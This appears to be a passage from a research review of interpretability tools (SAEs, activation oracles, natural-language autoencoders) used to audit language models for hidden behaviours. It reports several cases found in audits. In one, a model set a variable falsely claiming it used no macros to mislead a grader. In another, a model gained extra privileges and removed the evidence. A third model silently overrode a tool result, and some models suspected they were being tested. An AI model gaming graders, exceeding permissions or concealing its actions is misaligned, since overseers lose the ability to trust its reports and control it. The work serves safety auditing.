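In another test, closer to open-ended discovery, they averaged the activations over a whole document, which was a summary of a bill in Congress or a short Wikipedia passage, and asked each method for five main concepts. Retrieval covered 1.9 times as much of the content as the SAE and 1.6 times as much as the oracle. The SAE's descriptions were often generic. About a quarter of the oracle's concepts for the bills and nearly a third for the Wikipedia passages repeated earlier ones.

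The oracle did better than the SAE, but it beat retrieval, a search through stored text, only on the secret words. Retrieval did badly on the bills at first, so the researchers added legal documents to the database. An SAE or an oracle with the same weakness would have needed more training.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Model organisms, which are trained to have a hidden behaviour, may make these tools look better than they would on an ordinary model. A secret that comes from narrow training often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can find it by looking for anything out of place. The cause of a naturally occurring behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it does not stand out.

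AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) both found that how an organism is trained also affects audit results. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with medical biases about race, gender or age. SAE labels and two other tools that use activations all helped auditors find the racial bias, but one of these tools, steering towards honesty, made the audit worse for the age bias. Audits that used only conversation did better when the organism mentioned the bias more often in its written reasoning, which the auditor could read (correlation 0.79).

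In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in open models' replies to real user prompts, rather than in model organisms, and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misjudged the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

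They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. A true example changed its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and a false one by at most 15. Opus could use one of the tools up to five times, but could not test the edit. The table gives AUC scores on 1,294 examples from Gemma 3 27B, including results for two other predictors:

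| Available evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini perform considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. More tool calls did not help, and neither did giving Opus the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts.

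The tools did influence the answers. With the NLA, Opus became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had none, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link between them for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

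This is strong evidence that these tools add little when the question is which part of a prompt caused a behaviour. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because the question already names a possible cause. The predictor also had the full transcript, which often contains enough information for a good guess, but a hidden motive like the one in the Haiku organism may not appear there.

### Audits before release

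Anthropic has used NLAs in audits of its own models before release. In these audits, nobody knows in advance which hidden behaviours the model has, if any, so the strength of the evidence depends on whether another method can confirm what the NLA suggests.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions presented the user as a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts with five different languages, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into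 English but left the reply in the original language.

The training data confirms the explanation, but an auditor might have reached it without an NLA. *Would this change your answer?* reports that Opus could guess the causes in this and three other NLA case studies from only a description of the behaviour. An auditor would still have needed a reason to prefer the right guess over other plausible ones, and the NLA may have provided one.

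Other findings are harder to confirm. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite an instruction not to, and set a variable declaring that it had used no macros. The NLA described this as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing mention another case, in which an early version of the same model found a way to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. Bazzani and Mossing also report that researchers using NLAs found cases where Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to think about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

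Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a simpler case of reasoning about rewards in Opus 4.6. The system prompt implied a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. They edited the NLA's descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, rebuilt the activations, and added the difference to the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind. Šekrst and Geld point out a weaker interpretation, in which the edit only adds information about a penalty, as a sentence in the prompt would. If so, the experiment shows that the edited text can influence the model, but not that the original description was correct.

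NLA descriptions also suggest that models suspect they are being tested more often than their responses mention. The researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript if any description showed this suspicion. Such descriptions appeared in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% of ordinary Claude conversations.

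The researchers could not observe the model's belief, so they checked whether the measure changed when the belief should. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the measure, and making prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations. But on a test designed to tempt the model into blackmail, the NLA found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. The sampled tokens usually fell outside the relevant passage, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model believes a situation is real. The researchers did not compare the NLA with SAEs or probes, and they acknowledge that probes might work as well.

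### Checking a decoder with a dictionary

One investigation of Opus 4.6 combined the two methods. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later used that answer instead of the tool's. To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to a particular output. Latents for "ends with 91" were active on the original question, before the model called the tool. The final answer drew on both this earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the former.

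Each method made up for a weakness of the other. The NLA gave the researchers a specific idea to check, but its text could have been plausible and made up. They could test the idea with the graph because the dictionary had latents for the endings of both numbers. The test would have been much harder if the idea had involved a concept with no latent.

The graph supports only the claim about where the answer came from. The NLA's text also mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user. That interpretation still depends on the NLA's text.

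## How much of a decoder's text comes from the activation?

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an NLA described a user as a Russian speaker, although the user wrote in English. A claim like this could have three sources. The target model may have represented the user as Russian, and the verbalizer may have decoded this from the activation. The verbalizer may instead have recovered a word such as "vodka" from the activation and inferred the rest itself, which is text inversion. Or it may have produced the claim from what it learned in training, with little input from the activation.

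The sentence would look the same in each case, so each source needs its own test:

| Possible source | Test |
|---|---|
| The input text | Give a language model the text alone and see whether it makes the same claim |
| The decoder's own knowledge or habits | Give the decoder a different activation, or none |
| The target model's internal state | Keep the nearby text fixed, change the state, and see whether the claim changes |

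In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned the language before "vodka" appeared, so that word can't have been the source, but other clues in the prompt could have been. The decoder's own knowledge is particularly hard to rule out as a source, because most decoders start as copies of the target model and share much of its knowledge.

### Which claims hold up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied claims about the input text, which are the easiest to check. They ran their NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into separate claims and judge them against the text. Haiku made occasional mistakes. It rated about 64% of claims about a text's theme as true, compared with 28% of claims naming an entity and 24% of claims about details such as quotations.

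Most false claims were related to the text. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" (the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty), which the passage did not name. The verbalizer may have added the title, but the target model's activation may also have encoded it, in which case the claim would be accurate about the activation even though it was false about the text.

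True claims were also more likely to recur. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim made at the final token had also appeared at the earlier ones. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, whereas a random invention is unlikely to appear twice. However, recurrence does little to rule out habitual guesses, because a decoder may repeat the same guess at every token.

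Another check is to delete one claim at a time and measure how much the reconstructor's error rises. The error rose more when researchers removed a true claim than a false one, and more when they removed a false claim related to the text than an unrelated false claim. Both trends were too noisy to use for judging whether any particular claim was true.

These results cover only claims about the input. Nobody can use the input text to check a claim about what the model was planning, which is often what an auditor most wants to know.

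### Does training add false claims?

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought it might fall, because if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training should gradually replace the false ones.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied the same recipe to Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, and found that confabulation rose. The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, counted a claim as a confabulation if the source text contradicted it or did not support it. Late in training, 78–84% of claims were confabulations. For the NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the rate ranged from 76% for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to 93% for Qwen2.5 7B.

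Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies measured the trend. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a confabulation index. The index averages two ratios, one for unsupported claims and one for writing defects, each relative to its level after the warm start. If the share of unsupported claims stayed flat while writing defects doubled, the index would still rise from 1 to 1.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw writing quality decline, so their NLAs might have scored worse on this index too. Some disagreement remains, because unsupported claims and the share of text they occupied also rose when measured separately, by up to 11 percentage points.

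The warm start and the judge also differed. Lek and colleagues used a Qwen model to write the warm-start descriptions, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude. But neither difference seems to be the main cause. Denamganaï describes another experiment on Qwen2.5 7B in which Claude wrote the warm-start descriptions and judged the results, and the share of claims that fitted the text still fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training.

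The target models may therefore explain much of the remaining difference. Among the released NLAs, those for larger models made fewer unsupported claims, and Opus 4.6 is presumably much larger than the three models that Lek and colleagues retrained. Testing this would require running the same judge on checkpoints from small and large models. Outsiders can't do this for Claude because Anthropic released NLAs only for open models.

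The descriptions in the retrained NLAs became more informative even as they became less reliable. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that differ in one answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A second model then answered a question about one text, using either that text's description or the other's. After the warm start, it typically gave the correct answer about two to three times as much probability with the right description as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred training steps, it gave the correct answer about three to eleven times as much.

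### A warm start made of falsehoods

The researchers who planted the remark about Carthage also ran a harsher test on Qwen2.5 7B. They told Claude to write false statements for the warm start, then trained the NLA as usual. Denamganaï gives the results alongside those of an NLA with an ordinary warm start:

| Warm start | Claims that fit the text, before joint training | After joint training | Final FVE |
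|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False statements | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims did not fit the text.

Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly. Those words may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA whose warm start included only the paragraph about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. This agrees with Bazzani and Mossing's result for short quotations from the source text.

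The false statements could also help the reconstructor, because they varied with the text. For example, Claude's description of an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop falsely placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages. A reconstructor could learn that such a statement tends to accompany texts about textiles. A false statement that depends on the input can therefore survive training, unlike the remark about Carthage.

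The experiment shows that joint training does not reliably correct a bad warm start. This matters because even when Claude writes honest descriptions, it is guessing what another model is processing. However, the experiment covers only one small model trained on relatively little data, and nobody would deliberately use this warm start.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

To show why a good reconstruction only identifies an activation, Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that combines a list of words the activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with the explanation that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the vector. Deleting the explanation, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would then change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the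 rebuilt vector.

They contrast reconstruction scores with an experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The experiment could have exposed the mistake if the feature had not represented Texas, but a reconstruction score provides no comparable test for a false explanation.

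Denamganaï measured how much a false claim affects the score. In one description of a conversation about trademark compliance, for example, he changed "trademark" to "copyright". On average, one such false claim increased the angle between the rebuilt and original activations by 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, and a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Descriptions with a false claim still matched the right activation out of 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original descriptions.

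Chalnev's descriptions showed the same gap. They usually identified the right activation but often got details wrong. Linear probes also classified the same activations more accurately than his decoder did, so the activations contained information that the decoder left out or expressed badly.

Šekrst and Geld also reinterpret the experiment that deleted claims. Deleting related false claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, as expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject. True claims may matter most because they are the closest to that subject.

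This argument is convincing about the score, but it does not show that most descriptions are wrong, because the verbalizer's text also depends on its language ability and its warm start, and the Opus 4.6 NLA was usually right about themes. Researchers still have to check the descriptions' accuracy separately, because a high FVE cannot establish it.

### Vague answers from oracles

An activation oracle has no reconstruction score, but its text can also come from sources other than the activation. One source specific to oracles is the question, which can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording the question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10%. In one case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle's answer included a made-up rationale about memorable brand names. The researchers give more weight to what appears unprompted in an NLA's text, since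 no question could have suggested it.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* responds to tests in which the original oracles did poorly on reasoning transcripts from Qwen3 32B. A judge rated 49.4% of the oracles' answers as vague or generic. These are hard to use because a remark that fits most maths problems is usually true but rarely informative.

One of these tests held the nearby text fixed. The target model received problems that were either complete or missing a necessary piece of information. The oracle read activations from phrases such as "That means we only need to", which occurred in replies to both versions. It gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. However, the target model may not have detected the gap, in which case its activations would not have represented it.

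Another test examined sycophancy. It used questions on which the target changed its answer to match a hint about the user's preference but did not mention the hint in its written reasoning. Given activations from the whole reply, the oracle distinguished these replies from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.60. A linear probe reached 0.77, but that score is probably inflated because the researchers tested the probe on its own training examples.

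*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes much of the poor performance to a tendency to answer "no". On a related sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, but an AUC of 0.83 when scored by comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This is a good reason not to judge oracles by accuracy alone, but it explains the earlier AUC of 0.60 only if that was calculated from the oracle's final answers rather than these probabilities. Oracles trained specifically on several such tasks could consistently match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

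### Separating the activation from the text

Recovered text accounts for some of the oracles' successes. The researchers asked the oracle why Qwen3 32B changed course at about 2,300 points in its reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. When the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained.

The decoder's own knowledge can also produce correct answers. Qwen3 models have learned about some events that they misrepresent or refuse to discuss, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. An oracle made from Qwen3 has the same knowledge, and oracle training seems to weaken the refusals. The oracle sometimes revealed more of the censored information without an activation than with one. A correct answer about Tiananmen Square is therefore weak evidence of what the activation contained.

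Li and colleagues examined whether the descriptions from several decoders convey privileged information, meaning facts about the target model's internals that the decoder could not get from the input or its own knowledge. According to Denamganaï's summary, a model with only the input text could solve the existing benchmarks, and the descriptions often reflected the decoder's own knowledge rather than the target's. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a decoder uses anything beyond the text.

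Denamganaï also cites work by Anurin, who found that the released NLAs act largely as summarisers. A reconstructor for one model could use descriptions of another model's activations, though it performed worse by an amount equal to about 20–60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. A summary of the input would be useful to both models, but descriptions that mostly reported internal states peculiar to one model should not transfer so well.

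Planted secrets provide better evidence that decoders can read privileged information. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle was trained on the original Qwen, so it could not have learned a modified copy's secret word in training, yet it usually output the word. It could still have inferred the word from hints if the activations included any. Tests that read only the activation at the token opening the assistant's turn avoid this problem, because the model has not yet given a hint.

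A steering test also suggests that decoders use the activation. Researchers added a "pirate" direction to the target model's activations. At low strength, the model's text barely changed and a language model reading the text did not detect the change, but the oracle did. Decoders can therefore report information that is absent from the text. It is uncertain how much of an ordinary description comes from such information, because ordinary activations contain no deliberately added signal to check the description against.

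### Steering with edited descriptions

If a description is connected to what the model does, changing the description should make it possible to change the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.6 with the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They then:

1. Edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
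2. Passed the original description *z* and the edited one *z′* through the reconstructor *R*.
3. Took the difference, Δ = *R*(*z′*) − *R*(*z*).
4. Added it to the real activation *h* at the line break, with a strength α:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

At high enough strength, the lines no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some continuations were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

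The edited description contained "mouse", so the added vector might just have made that word more likely everywhere. The experiment with rewards for even numbers is better in this respect, because changing "reward" to "penalty" introduces no odd number for the model to repeat. But that result depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

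Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words have an effect but deny that this validates the description. In their view, "mouse" directs the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and the model's output changes because its activation has moved there. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into effective directions, but it is weaker evidence that the verbalizer chose the right words. A useful comparison would be to edit a claim known to be false, such as an invented quotation, and see whether that changes the output just as much.

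### Checks that do not rely on the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the two halves of an NLA pass information through a private code. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore seems to use mostly the ordinary meaning of the text. This does not test whether the descriptions are accurate, because the reconstructor could also use the ordinary meaning of a false sentence.

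Independent methods have confirmed some important claims, as with the faulty training data that caused the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks are most readily available for ordinary behaviour. An auditor looking for a hidden objective in a production model may have no training document to find and no known answer to compare with the decoder's claim.

Evaluation awareness falls in between. The NLA measure passed the tests described earlier, but Šekrst and Geld argue that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" could produce the same results without the model believing that it is being tested. The experiments support the claim that the NLA detects something related to testing, but they don't show that it is a belief.

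One could instead ask the model directly whether it thinks a transcript is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this would let it draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, and would rely on an honest answer. A verbalizer receives only one activation, so they suspect it has less chance to draw new conclusions. This is a sensible reason to compare the two methods, but a single activation can encode a lot of text, and the verbalizer can reason about what it recovers.

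### Rewarding more than a single point

Lek and colleagues propose changing the reconstruction objective. They show that the usual loss can ignore useful information even with a perfect reconstructor. If all activations have length 1 and **m** is the average of the activations compatible with a description, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖**m**‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Without a description, **m** is zero and the error is 2. The descriptions "horizontal" and "right or up" are equally informative, because each leaves two possible directions, but only the second lowers the loss. With "horizontal", right and left average to zero, so the error remains 2. With "right or up", the two directions are closer together, so the error falls to about 0.59.

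An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description "horizontal" helps by ruling out up. The verbalizer's reward combines results from many noise levels, so it can reflect the whole range of activations that fit a description.

Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful as ordinary ones for answering questions about the source, and contained fewer unsupported claims:

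| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Ordinary NLA, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | | 81.3% | 72.8% |

This is an improvement, but most claims are still unsupported. The new reward measures how well the text predicts an activation and, like the old one, does not measure whether a claim is true. The two methods also differ in how they train and update the reconstructor, so the objective may not account for the whole difference. The approach should have more effect on descriptions that omit useful distinctions than on falsehoods that happen to identify the right activation.

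### Rewarding text that matches the source

AVPO, introduced by Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, rewards agreement with the source text directly. A decoder first learns to rebuild a short text from its last activation. It then writes eight versions of each text, and a scoring system prefers those that preserve the gist, the details, and the exact names and numbers:

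reward = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × names and numbers

Preference training makes the better versions more likely than the worse ones. A separate model answers questions by reading only the rebuilt text. Users can inspect that text to tell whether the decoder or the answering step introduced a mistake.

On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, preference training raised a small decoder's overall score for gist and detail from 0.39 to 0.62. The best earlier decoder that Zhao and colleagues tested scored 0.49, though they did not test an NLA. The training also made more than a third of the small decoder's outputs highly repetitive.

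The decoders' errors differed most clearly on one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. Three other decoders invented a patient's name in 87–99% of cases, while AVPO did so in 10%. But AVPO gave the correct name only 3% of the time, compared with 1–9% for the others, so it mostly left names out. The separate answering step may have helped, since the answering model can decline to give a name when the rebuilt text contains none, whereas the other decoders had to answer directly from the activation. Preference training does not seem to explain the low rate of invented names, which was 6% before that training.

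AVPO is designed for text inversion. It makes statements about the input more faithful and easier to inspect, but it does not reward describing a belief or plan that the input does not express. Bazzani and Mossing's reward for verifiable claims had a similar limitation. Denamganaï suggests training NLAs to favour true descriptions over closely matched false ones, which would reward the distinction that reconstruction misses. For claims about internal states, this requires knowing which description is true, so planted behaviours, where the truth is known, are an obvious place to start.

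An easier remedy is to ask an oracle the same question several times. On the secret-word task, *Building Better Activation Oracles* sampled ten answers per case and kept the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. Filtering by agreement helps when errors vary between samples, but it could preserve a mistake that comes from the decoder's biases.

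### Omissions and inventions

SAEs and decoders both omit information, but their false positives are usually different. When an SAE misleads an investigator, the cause is often a label that is wrong or too narrow, as with the latent for Italian places. An SAE can also add part of a direction that is absent from the activation, as happens in feature hedging. Unlike a decoder, however, it cannot invent a quotation or a motive for a particular transcript.

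| Kind of error | SAE | Activation decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No latent exists, or the right one does not fire | The text leaves the concept out |
| Wrong description | The label misdescribes what the latent responds to | The text gets a name, number or relationship wrong |
| Invention | A latent adds a correlated direction that is absent | The text contains a claim with no basis in the input or activation |

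An error in a latent's label is easier to correct than an error in a decoder's text. A latent applies the same rule to every activation, so a researcher can collect cases where it fires, see that its label is wrong, and correct it for all future uses. A decoder writes new text each time. Correcting a description that names an invented king doesn't prevent the next description from naming another, so the researcher has to check the important claims in each one.
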